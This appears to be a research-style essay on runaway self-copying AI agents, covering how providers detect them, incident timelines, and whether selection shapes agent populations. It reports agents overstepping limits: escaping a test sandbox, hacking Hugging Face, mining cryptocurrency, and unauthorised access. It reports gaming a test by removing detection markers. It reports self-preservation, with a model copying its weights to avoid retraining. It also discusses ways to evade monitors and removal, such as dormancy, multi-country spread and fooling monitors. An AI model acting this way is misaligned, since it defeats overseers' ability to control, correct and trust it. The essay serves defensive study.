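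A provider can check customers' identities without having to recognise runaway agents, but the checks affect every customer. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, supports the aim of the 2024 proposal but objects to how much information it would collect. To find out which customers are foreign, a cloud company would have to ask Americans for proof of their status too. It would also have to keep foreign customers' addresses, payment details and records of when they used their accounts, and hand them over if the government asked. CDT argues that this could conflict with European privacy law, and that the duty to report some AI training would break an American law against disclosing customers' information without legal process. Sastry and colleagues similarly warn that controls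 on compute could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power.

Their proposal to exempt small-scale compute would spare most legitimate users, but it would also exempt a runaway population while it has few copies and is easiest to eliminate. A compromise would be to require stricter checks only when an account starts to behave suspiciously. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests that financial companies decide in advance when an apparent agent should have to prove who is behind it. Most customers would avoid the extra checks, but so would any runaway agents whose behavior went unnoticed.

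## Observability: what providers see, and how soon

A provider can close a runaway agent's account in moments, but first it has to know which account to close. Observability is how far someone who is able to act can see that copies exist and what they are doing. Turning a copy's activity into a response takes four steps:

1. Something records the activity.
2. Somebody notices that it is abnormal.
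3. An investigator traces it to its source.
4. Somebody with the power to stop it does so.

A copy can keep copying itself until the last step is finished, so the delays add up. If it makes new copies at a steady rate, R is that rate multiplied by the total delay, so halving the total delay halves R.

Usually nothing records the movements of an invading species such as rabbits, so people learn of a new population when somebody comes across it. Biologists likewise recognised the Tasmanian devil's facial tumour only after it had been spreading for years.

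A file-only agent is much easier to watch because every call to its model passes through the provider's servers. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, so the provider may be able to read what an agent intends to do. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models of early 2026 relied on written reasoning for hard tasks.

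The provider's billing system keeps a record too. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Mandiant in which an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000. A single agent that spends this much so quickly is easy to spot. But at the earlier estimate of $10.80 an hour per copy, the same money would pay for about 4,600 busy file-only copies for an hour, and if each had its own account, no single bill would look unusual.

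### The Hugging Face attack

Incidents with real agents give some idea of how long the four steps take. None of those described here involved a self-spreading population, so they are evidence only about detection and response.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts open models. OpenAI had given them computer security problems to solve in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the Internet. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They also left one another notes in an internal software repository. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

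| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board and finds cases of forbidden Internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to a test but let the test continue |
| 5 July | After the repository fails, staff discover that agents had taken control of it, and take it offline |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests, and agents reach the Internet again the next day |
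| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raises a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and starts shutting them down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

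OpenAI traced the attack nine days after it began and 55 days after a team had first seen the message board. By 27 June, two weeks before the attack, OpenAI had already recorded the activity, noticed it and traced it to the right test, but the staff on duty decided that the test could go on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) includes this among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The decision probably seemed more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight, because staff can easily dismiss an alarm about hacking when that is what they are testing.

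OpenAI's response on 5 July was too narrow. Its staff revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found, but the agents found another way out the day after the tests resumed. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand how important the message board was.

After the attack, each company had only part of the explanation. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly because it uses a language model to sort its security alerts, but it couldn't tell which model was driving the agents. OpenAI had the agents' records but wasn't looking for an attack on another company. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

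Even complete records take work to understand. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events, which it used AI agents to analyse in hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the analysis, so it switched to an open model on its own machines. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents under investigation had done. More than a thousand agents had used the message board, and the investigators relied heavily on AI tools to make sense of the transcripts, according to ITWeb's *The trillion-dollar AI bet needs a security strategy*. A provider tracking a large number of copies would have the same difficulty, and would also have to work out which accounts belonged together.

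The tests ran without the automatic review system that checks agents in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later ran that system on some records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging for detecting file-only agents on ordinary accounts. However, OpenAI already knew these records were bad, and it gives no rate of false alarms. The system's usefulness among millions of legitimate customers depends on that rate.

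### Slower and stranger cases

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent probably reached no personal medical information, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). OpenAI learned of the access in August, one to three months later.

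A hosted agent leaves a record with its provider from the start, so the delay most likely came from the second step. Opening a file on a statistics website looks much like the research the agent was supposed to be doing. The website's owner is also better placed than a model provider to know which files are meant to be public.

The first sign of trouble with Alibaba's ROME agent was a cloud firewall alert about suspicious traffic from the servers on which researchers were training it. They first treated it as an ordinary security incident, such as a faulty setting or a break-in from outside. The alerts kept returning, and the researchers compared their times with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with the agent's actions. Some of it came from mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked the agent to do. The traffic was easier to trace than in the Hugging Face case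 because Alibaba had both the firewall's records and the agent's.

An alert outsider can sometimes stop an agent before it does any harm. ITWeb reports that the AI Security Institute ran a test more than 100 times, and agents took unauthorised action on the live Internet in ten of those runs. In one of the ten, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer read the code and rejected it.

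Most incidents take far longer to reach the public than the Hugging Face attack did. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, has collected 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents did harmful things their operators hadn't intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies presumably noticed many of these incidents well before they disclosed them. But the list can't include incidents nobody noticed or reported, so it may also understate how long agents go unnoticed.

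Slow disclosure matters most to other providers, because an agent that loses one account can open another elsewhere. Disclosures included the exact model and version for only 12% of the incidents and a full account of the cause for 24%, so another provider would have few details to search for.

### METR's assessment of four developers

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, before the July attack, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and studied non-public information about how each company used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment need not copy itself, but a runaway population that began inside an AI company would count as one.

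METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

What happened in July roughly fits this assessment. For weeks, agents did things nobody had authorised, but once OpenAI made stopping them a priority, its staff took only hours to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 repositories that carried the agents' messages. The rest took longer, and OpenAI found and shut down a last related version of the model on 29 July. The agents were trying to pass tests, though, and survival was at most a means to that. A group determined to keep running would be a harder test of METR's conclusion.

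The conclusion may also soon be out of date, since METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a new assessment for late 2026. The companies also had some influence over the first assessment, as they could withdraw without public notice and keep their non-public information out of the report.

METR has since tested OpenAI's internal monitoring more closely. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, published in October 2026, reports an estimate that 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's stronger internal agents was eligible for monitoring. Gaps in monitoring usually follow particular tools or settings, so a few agents could be outside it altogether. If the gaps instead fell at random on individual calls, an agent making ten calls would have only about one chance in a million of missing coverage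 on all of them, even at 75%. METR also found several vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has fixed, but METR hasn't checked the fixes.

In an earlier exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. METR thinks current models would find this kind of deliberate concealment very hard, because they have to write down their reasoning on hard tasks.

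### Copies that no model provider can see

These safeguards depend on a company that runs the model and can read what passes through it. A copy that carries its own weights and runs on somebody else's machine makes no calls to a model provider. It may still write out its reasoning, but the text stays on a machine whose owner doesn't know the copy is there. If the copy rents its GPU, the cloud host sees little more than an account and a processor load.

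Hugging Face's investigators could not tell whether the agents that attacked the company used a hosted model or an open one. If the agents had run an open model on stolen machines, no other company would have had their records, and the investigation might have gone no further than Hugging Face's own logs. There would also have been no model account to close.

Finding such copies is therefore mostly up to the owners of the machines, and many don't keep track of the agents they installed themselves. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"* reports a poll of security leaders by the software company ServiceNow, in which 53% had a complete record of the agents they were running, 31% could monitor them in real time, and 24% had found agents that nobody had registered. ServiceNow sells tools for managing agents, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but many machines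 would go unwatched even if the failure rates were half as high.

In October 2026, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI agents had reached confidential company data. The agents went undetected, according to the headline of Abdullahi (2026), *AI Agents Accessed Corporate Data Without Detection, India Warns*. In December, the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that was looking for cloud login credentials. Related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026). Close monitoring at one company therefore doesn't prevent a copy of the agent from succeeding at another.

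### Detection times and copying times

In a survey by the cybersecurity company Trellix, 600 corporate security chiefs estimated that they take about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond, Help Net Security reports. These incidents include employees' mistakes and abuses as well as those caused by AI agents, which accounted for only 28% of the total on average. Fifteen hours may be optimistic for agents, since only 36% of the security leaders in ServiceNow's poll said they could contain an agent incident within a day.

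An attack can be over long before that. Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA* relays an unverified account by David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, of an attack on one of his customers. He said a group of AI agents stole data and encrypted the company's files within 14 minutes. The company noticed about four and a half hours later, and only because its systems had started to fail.

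Copying a large model takes longer. In Palisade's chain across four rented machines, each copy took about 54 minutes, so a copy that survived for fifteen hours could make 16 or 17 attempts. The table combines that pace with the laboratory success rates, leaving out refusals.

| Success rate per attempt | R if copies last 7 hours | R if copies last 15 hours | Lifespan at which R is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
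| 6% (Qwen3.5-122B, third generation) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15 hours |
| 19% (Qwen3.5-122B, first generation) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.7 hours |
| 33% (Qwen3.6-27B) | 2.6 | 5.6 | 2.7 hours |

A fifteen-hour response would barely contain the weakest of these replicators, and defenders would have less than three hours to contain the strongest. These figures are based on the assumptions that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and that easy targets never run out, so R would be lower outside the laboratory.

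Providers have far more time to act when copies reproduce slowly. A copy of the Toronto worm took about four days to produce another, so removing every copy within fifteen hours would cut R to about 0.16. With the same limit, R would be about 0.06 for a copy that pays for its own compute and needs ten days to save for its successor.

But both figures apply only if every copy is removed equally fast. Suppose that owners remove 90% of a Toronto-like worm's copies after fifteen hours, while the other 10% stay on neglected machines for 60 days. If targets don't run out, each neglected copy makes about 15 more, and the average R is about 1.6. Removing the 90% twice as fast would barely lower R. Halving the share of copies on neglected machines, to 5%, would lower it to about 0.9, and the population would die out.

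## Planning and blind variation: whether selection still matters

In the last example, the copies on neglected machines produce most of the descendants. If they landed there by luck, their descendants are no more likely than other copies to find a neglected machine, and the mix of copies stays the same. But if something in their files led them there, their descendants inherit it, and such copies become more common with each generation. This is natural selection, and it can change a population even if no copy intends it. A virus can adapt only in this way, but an AI agent can also work out what will help it, so selection might matter much less in a population of agents.

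### The conditions for selection

Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ, that their offspring tend to inherit the differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring they leave. Boudry credits these minimal conditions to the biologist Richard Lewontin. They don't require genes or living things, so programs can meet them. In Tierra, a digital world, small self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. Over many generations, Tierra has produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception, all without human direction.

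The conditions don't mention where the differences come from either. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative people produce ideas by "blind" variation and then keep the best ones. Variation is blind when whoever or whatever produces the variants doesn't know beforehand which will work, so it need not be completely random. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, describes each idea by how likely the person was to produce it, how useful it proves, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness, which makes blindness a matter of degree. A toad's mutations are almost entirely blind, while an engineer who applies a known repair has good reason to expect it to work. An agent that edits its own files is somewhere in between, because a language model can often predict that a change will help but is also often wrong.

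Gabora (2013) objects that creative work doesn't fit Campbell's theory. Each sketch a painter makes changes the standard by which the painter judges the next, so the sketches are not rivals in one generation. The objection applies to a single agent that keeps revising its own notes, but not to a thousand copies that run at the same time and compete for the same customers or GPUs.

### What foresight changes

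A planner can reject a bad variant without building it. At the earlier estimates, a model call costs about 18 cents and a new copy needs $250, so an agent could think through nearly 1,400 changes for the price of testing one in a new copy. Evolution without foresight has to build every variant, and most of the harmful ones lead to a death.

An agent can also pass on what it learns, whereas a toad that learns a better route can't pass it on through its eggs. The recipient doesn't have to be the agent's descendant. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this with bacteria, which can pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from different lineages. A language model might go further by predicting which function it needs to survive and then finding code that provides it.

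Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, estimate how much time this could save. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which pays off in any generation. A lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing an action equals the chance that the action pays off. Lo and Zhao then raise that chance from 40% to 60% for one of the actions, so that almost everybody's behaviour is wrong. One individual in 10,000 already has the right behaviour. The population can adapt in three ways:

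- Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, and the population adapts only as the rare lineage takes over.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, each generation also learns. It closes 10% of the gap between its behaviour and the best behaviour, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- Under agent-directed evolution, each generation first tries out a variant that closes up to half of the gap, and then learns as well.

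The Darwinian population needs about 145 generations to recover 99% of the lost growth, the Lamarckian one needs 22, and the agent-directed one needs 6.2. Trying ten variants per generation instead of one lowers the agent-directed figure only to 3.9.

The model favors the agents by assuming that every variant they try is a change in the right direction. Real agents make changes that don't work, and more than half of the Toronto worm's attempts on machines failed. The result therefore shows how much good foresight would help, but not how much foresight agents have.

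### Agents that plan in a population that doesn't

Agents can plan without anyone having planned where their population is going. Suppose that 1,000 file-only agents do bookkeeping for paying clients. When work piles up, 990 of them start a helper, and they leave an average of one working copy each before they are removed. The other ten made a note after a very busy week to start helpers in advance, and they leave an average of 1.2 copies each. Both policies are sensible, the clients are equally satisfied, and new copies inherit their parents' notes.

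| Generation | Agents without the note | Agents with the note | Share with the note | Average R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 1% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 990 | 62 | 6% | 1.01 |
| 26 | 990 | 1,145 | 54% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 990 | 14,698 | 94% | 1.19 |

After 40 generations nearly every agent has the note, and the population is growing by 19% a generation instead of staying level. If there were only enough work for 1,000 agents and the shortage affected both kinds equally, the shares would be the same as in the growing population, and only about 60 agents without the note would remain. No agent intended this, since each planned for its own clients, and the note spread because agents with it left more copies. To plan the population's course, someone would have to track the shares and be able to change them.

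Foresight may slow this kind of drift without stopping it. Lo and Zhao also consider agents that improve towards the wrong target. These agents reach it as quickly as they would the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection still favours the rare lineage with the right behaviour, but its advantage shrinks as the other agents get closer to that behaviour. By Lo and Zhao's formula, if the other agents aim for 55% when 60% would be best, the rare lineage needs about 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population. It would need about 114 if the others stayed at 40%.

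Lo and Zhao treat the right behaviour as what developers intend, so they welcome the correction. In a runaway population, however, the same process would favour behaviour that leaves more copies, pulling agents away from their tasks and towards spreading. This shift would be slowest among agents whose plans already made them spread nearly as fast as they could, since selection would have little left to improve.

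### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues in four steps that selection will shape AI systems even while companies are building them.

1. Natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary.
2. AI systems compete and vary, because rival companies and armed forces develop them and keep the ones that serve them best.
3. Selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, so the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits.
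4. If those agents are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* predicts that competition will produce agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whatever intentions the AI may have. By this definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs has behaved selfishly, because people lose some control over how those systems work.

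*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, mainly rejects the third step. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for selection, but so does dog breeding, which has produced animals that suit people. They think evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent planners direct it. Companies, customers and regulators mostly want obedient and helpful systems, so competition between companies should favour those traits. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that the test of domestication is who controls reproduction. Breeders kill a dog that attacks people, or at least don't let it mate. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates.

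By this test, an agent that copies itself without permission is feral. Boudry and Friederich agree that feral AIs competing in a truly Darwinian way could be a grave danger. Their reply is therefore strong against Hendrycks's picture of the AI market, where people still decide which systems to keep, but it is no reason to worry less about a population that has already escaped. Even in an escaped population, the third step is not certain, because selection favours whatever leaves more copies. That could be deception or charm, as with the "awakened" personas that people spread by sharing prompts.

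### Evolvable AI and the dispute over breeding

How variants arise is a separate question from who chooses among them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), for example, assumes that humans control how many descendants each program gets (its fitness), while the programs determine what those descendants are like. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

| | People decide which variants continue | Nobody decides |
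|---|---|---|
| Variation is blind | Dog breeding | Cane toads and viruses |
| Variation is partly foreseen | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Runaway agents that edit their own files |

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard such systems as a step towards evolution without human control. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents produce offspring. He is right that people control the selection, but that doesn't guarantee they get the agents they want. Lo and Zhao describe one descendant that achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use.

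Müller and his co-authors say that farmers could keep control of the animals they bred because they selected for things like fur colour and milk, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people stay in control. Boudry points to chess programs, which have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. That example is weak because a chess program can't rent a server or send an email, however well it plays. An AI agent can do both, so making it more capable gives it more ways to act outside its owner's control.

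Müller and his co-authors also disagree with Boudry about open models, which thousands of people can copy and modify. They think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that thousands of medieval farmers bred crops and dogs without a central programme, and that having many breeders with different tastes makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish in the same way. His argument is persuasive as long as a person decides to make each copy, but it no longer applies once the agents make that decision themselves.

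Müller and colleagues, replying to Boudry, add that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If an agent fails badly once in 10,000 tasks, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but a million tasks in use would produce about 100 failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that the method has risks but notes that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without understanding genetics. But a company that misses a fault may already have installed it in millions of places, whereas a dog breeder's mistake affects one litter.

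Despite these differences, Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and his co-authors want "absolute and complete" human control over AI reproduction to be central.

### How many generations it would take

Boudry also thinks a drive to survive or dominate would take a very long time to evolve. He writes of thousands of generations in one essay and millions in another. The time this would take depends on how fast the replicator copies itself. At 54 minutes per copy, the pace of Palisade's chain across four machines, a thousand generations would take 37 days and a million would take about a century. For an agent that needs ten days to save up for each copy, a thousand generations would take 27 years.

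Lo and Zhao's results suggest that foresight could shorten this a great deal, but only for traits that agents are trying to acquire. An agent trying to do its bookkeeping faster may improve within a few generations. It won't develop a general urge to survive in the same way unless it or whoever evaluates it is aiming for that. An agent might instead protect itself because it can't finish a task once it's switched off. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), considers this route more doubtful than selection because it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation.

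A replicator's behavior after it escapes also depends on the traits it starts with. When Müller and his co-authors asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment", Boudry objected that the pandemic coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems have always been under human control. They answered that they had meant only that people knew the dangers beforehand and could have regulated them better. A commenter on Boudry's earlier essay added that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Australia's rabbits support the point, since tame ones mostly failed to spread before Austin's partly wild shipment arrived. Newly escaped agents would likewise start with whatever helpfulness and caution their developers had trained into them.

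Selection would therefore probably have little effect early in an outbreak. Palisade's simulated population went from one copy to 13,000 in fewer than fourteen doublings. In the bookkeeping example, only 6% of agents had the note after ten generations. Selection has more time to act on a population that persists for months or years.

### Copying fidelity

Exact copying produces no new variation for selection to act on. Computers can copy a 119-gigabyte file without changing a bit, and then verify the copy. If a population started with several different agents and copied them all exactly, the best spreader could still take over, but evolution would then stop. It would continue only if something changed the copies, such as an edit to the files, a new entry in an agent's memory or further training of the weights.

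An agent's copies can inherit its prompts, memories, tools and code. Rana and Singh list these sources of variation among the things regulators should check, along with whether the changes last. They cite Continual Harness, a 2026 system in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Variation is therefore plentiful among file-only agents, because an agent changes a little whenever it makes a note.

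Inheritance is less certain, because agents also delete and rewrite their notes. Suppose that each new bookkeeping agent has a 20% chance of losing the note about starting helpers early. An agent with the note still leaves an average of 1.2 copies, but only 0.96 copies that have the note, so the note gradually disappears even though it helps agents spread. It can become more common only if more than five in six copies keep it. Biologists call this limit the error threshold. Agents that constantly revise their memories may change too much for selection to have much effect on them.

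The Toronto worm ran for a week on a small test network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that it improved its own code several times after failing to break into a machine or copy itself, though the researchers had not told it to. The worm made each change in response to a particular problem, so the changes were not blind. Such a change matters to selection only if later copies carry it and leave more copies as a result. If a fix stays on one machine, that is learning rather than selection. A week was also too short for much selection, since the longest chain of copies had seven generations. Over seven generations, the note in the bookkeeping example would spread from 1% of agents to only 3.5%.

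Each new copy of the worm also received its parent's knowledge of which targets remained, and any password that one copy found became available to all the others. Sharing spreads a useful discovery much faster than inheritance could, but it weakens selection among the copies, because the copy that found a password has no advantage over the rest. The discovery raises the whole population's R without changing the mix of copies. However, the researchers had built the sharing system themselves. Agents that had to compete for the same customers might keep their discoveries to themselves, and selection would then favour the ones that made the best discoveries.

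### Whether a population could halt its own evolution

A farsighted agent has a reason to dislike selection, which may replace it with descendants that no longer care about its task. Bostrom raised a similar worry about humanity's descendants in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), where he wrote that evolution could keep producing complex and intelligent life but gradually eliminate everything we care about. He argued that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change the fitness function so that the traits people value no longer put their owners at a disadvantage.

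A population of agents could try this by agreeing to limit copying and removing any copies that broke the rule. In the bookkeeping example, removing one in six of the new copies that had the note would cancel their advantage. But the agents would first have to find those copies, which is the same problem hosting companies have with runaway agents. They would have some time to do it, because if one agent in a population of 10,000 stopped obeying the rule and left 1.2 copies a generation while the others left one, its descendants would need about 50 generations to equal the rest in number. The agreement would have to include every group of agents, because a group that limited its own copying could lose its customers and GPUs to one that didn't.

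Agents have another option that living things lack. They could copy themselves exactly and reject any copy whose files differed from the original, which would end variation. But then nothing a copy learned could outlast it. Freezing only the rules about copying, and leaving the rest of their memory free to change, might not be enough, because almost anything an agent learns about doing its job could affect how many copies it leaves. The note in the bookkeeping example looked like ordinary advice about managing a busy week.

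The agents could avoid that drawback by pooling what they learned in one central store that updated every copy in the same way. But somebody would have to control the store, which would give defenders a single target to take over, as police took over Emotet's servers.

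## Planning by agents: evading removal, or holding back

An agent that wants to protect its goals might limit its own copying, but it could use the same foresight to escape removal. Planning can therefore raise or lower R, depending on the agent's goals and how it expects people to respond.

### How foresight could help agents spread

Slammer's copies kept sending the same packet after network operators began filtering it, whereas an agent that plans can look for another route when one is blocked. The Toronto worm did this to a limited extent when it used three flaws newer than its model, though only with published information that the researchers had supplied.

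Patching is less effective against a replicator that can use several routes. Suppose every machine has three weaknesses and its owner has an 80% chance of closing each one. A worm that can use only one of them can enter 20% of machines, while a worm that can use any of the three can enter 49%. To bring the second worm down to 20%, owners would have to close each weakness about 93% of the time.

A planner could also put copies in many countries, so that no single government could remove them all. If ten countries each had an independent 90% chance of removing the copies on their territory, the chance that all ten would succeed would be about 35%. WannaCry reached about 150 countries without planning, but a planner could favour places where the response is slow. Palisade's chain across three continents doesn't show that agents would choose to spread this way, because the researchers chose the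 machines.

Copies could also stay inactive until defenders relax. Suppose that a copy makes a new one every four days, and that defenders on high alert remove active copies after two days, so R is 0.5. A month later the alert has faded and active copies last ten days, so R would be 2.5 for any copy that stayed inactive and survived. Counting the copies lost during the wait, R rises above 1 only if more than 40% survive the month. Waiting that long would cost a file-only copy about $130 in model calls at the earlier rate of 18 cents an hour, plus server rent.

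Finally, an agent that plans could persuade people to help it. Users spread the "awakened" personas of 2025 without being paid, though there is no evidence that the personas planned this.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single switch could turn off a powerful AI system running on many computers. Companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use. Researchers don't yet know whether these defences would stop a system designed to evade them.

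### Deterrence and bargaining

A planner can also foresee that spreading will provoke a response. Suppose an agent cares only about how much work it gets done, and will do 100 hours of work if it stays where it is. If it copies itself without permission, it and its copies will do 1,000 hours of work if nobody finds out, and none if somebody does. Copying then yields more work on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 90%. If copying would only double the work, any chance of discovery above 50% would deter the agent.

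Deterrence therefore works best on agents with modest aims. It fails if the agent expects its owner to shut it down anyway, because the agent then has nothing to lose. But if the owner promised it another 400 hours of work in return for staying put, a 50% chance of discovery would deter even the more ambitious agent.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib, a law professor, proposes a legal basis for such bargains. AI systems would have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who unreasonably interfered with them, so that how they treat people would depend on how people treat them. His proposal is for future systems that coherently pursue their own goals, which only partly conflict with ours. Bargaining with a population that has already escaped would be harder, since one copy may be unable to commit the others to an agreement.

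Deterrence is also weaker when each copy looks after itself. Making one more copy barely raises the chance of a crackdown, and all the copies share that risk, while the parent gets the benefit. Copies that shared a goal would take the risk to the others into account. But an agent that holds back only because it fears a crackdown loses that reason once it expects that it could survive one, whereas an agent trained to refuse might still hold back.

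### Why an AI might not want to improve itself

Another possible source of restraint is an agent's concern for its own goals. The usual expectation, stated in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, is that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many would decline. He takes three common reasons for people to fear advanced AI and applies them to an AI that is thinking of building a better one:

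1. A highly capable system can have almost any goal, so a successor may not share its maker's.
2. Self-protection and resources are useful for most goals, so the successor may compete with its maker or destroy it.
3. Nobody knows how to make sure that a system ends up with the intended goals.

The third point applies even if the maker trains its successor with the same rewards it received. In Salib's example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips has learned to value bending metal. Its successor discovers that casting produces more clips, and learns to value casting instead. The successor is better by the original standard, but the first AI sees it as a rival that wastes metal. Something similar happened in a real experiment, where an AI that had learned to open chests with scarce keys went on collecting keys it didn't need when they were plentiful. An AI also couldn't count on undoing an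 improvement after trying it, because, as Salib points out, the changed system would want to keep its new goals.

Whether an AI holds back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and giving a successor the right goals. Salib thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest and giving a successor the right goals the hardest. An AI that gained the abilities from easiest to hardest would see the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it could give a successor the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs can influence it. This is hard to test, because developers can keep improving models even if the models would rather hold back.

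Salib cites GPT-4's ability to explain the danger as evidence that AIs would recognise it. But a model that can explain a risk may not act on it. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) let OpenClaw agents read posts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and recorded whether the agents rewrote the file that describes their character. Agents running on more capable models did so without being told to, while those on weaker models left the file alone. When the original file put security first, agents mostly kept it unchanged. In this experiment, then, agents were cautious about changing themselves because of their instructions, not because they were more capable. However, the researchers tested only four open models, and editing a text file is a much smaller step than training a successor.

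### Whether the argument covers exact copies

An exact copy has the same goals as the original, so Salib's main reason for restraint disappears. He gives two other reasons. First, groups often behave in ways that none of their members want, as companies and governments do. Second, if an agent's goal refers to itself, its copy is a competitor. For example, if each of two copies has the goal of bending as much metal as possible itself, they will fight over the metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself.

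This seems less convincing for agents that take most of their goals from written instructions. An agent told to keep a website running has no obvious reason to care which copy does it, but one told to maximise its own income might care, especially if the copies would compete for the same customers.

An agent still has reason to fear changed goals in file-only copies that edit their notes or switch to a different model. It has the least reason to fear them in copies with identical weights and files, yet restraint would be most useful there because no model provider can switch those copies off.

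If this fear had influenced the agents in Palisade's experiments, the Claude and GPT agents should have refused more often than the Qwen agents, because Claude and GPT were installing another company's model instead of their own. But refusal rates varied about equally widely in both groups. Air and colleagues report that the Qwen agents frequently objected to unauthorised access, a concern unrelated to changed goals.

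Concern for its goals can even give an agent a reason to copy itself. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and others in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. In controlled tests, the model copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. An exact copy would preserve the goals that retraining was about to change. By Salib's reasoning, an agent has a reason not to build a better successor, but it may have a reason to make an identical copy when somebody threatens to change it.

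### Tests of whether agents choose to copy themselves

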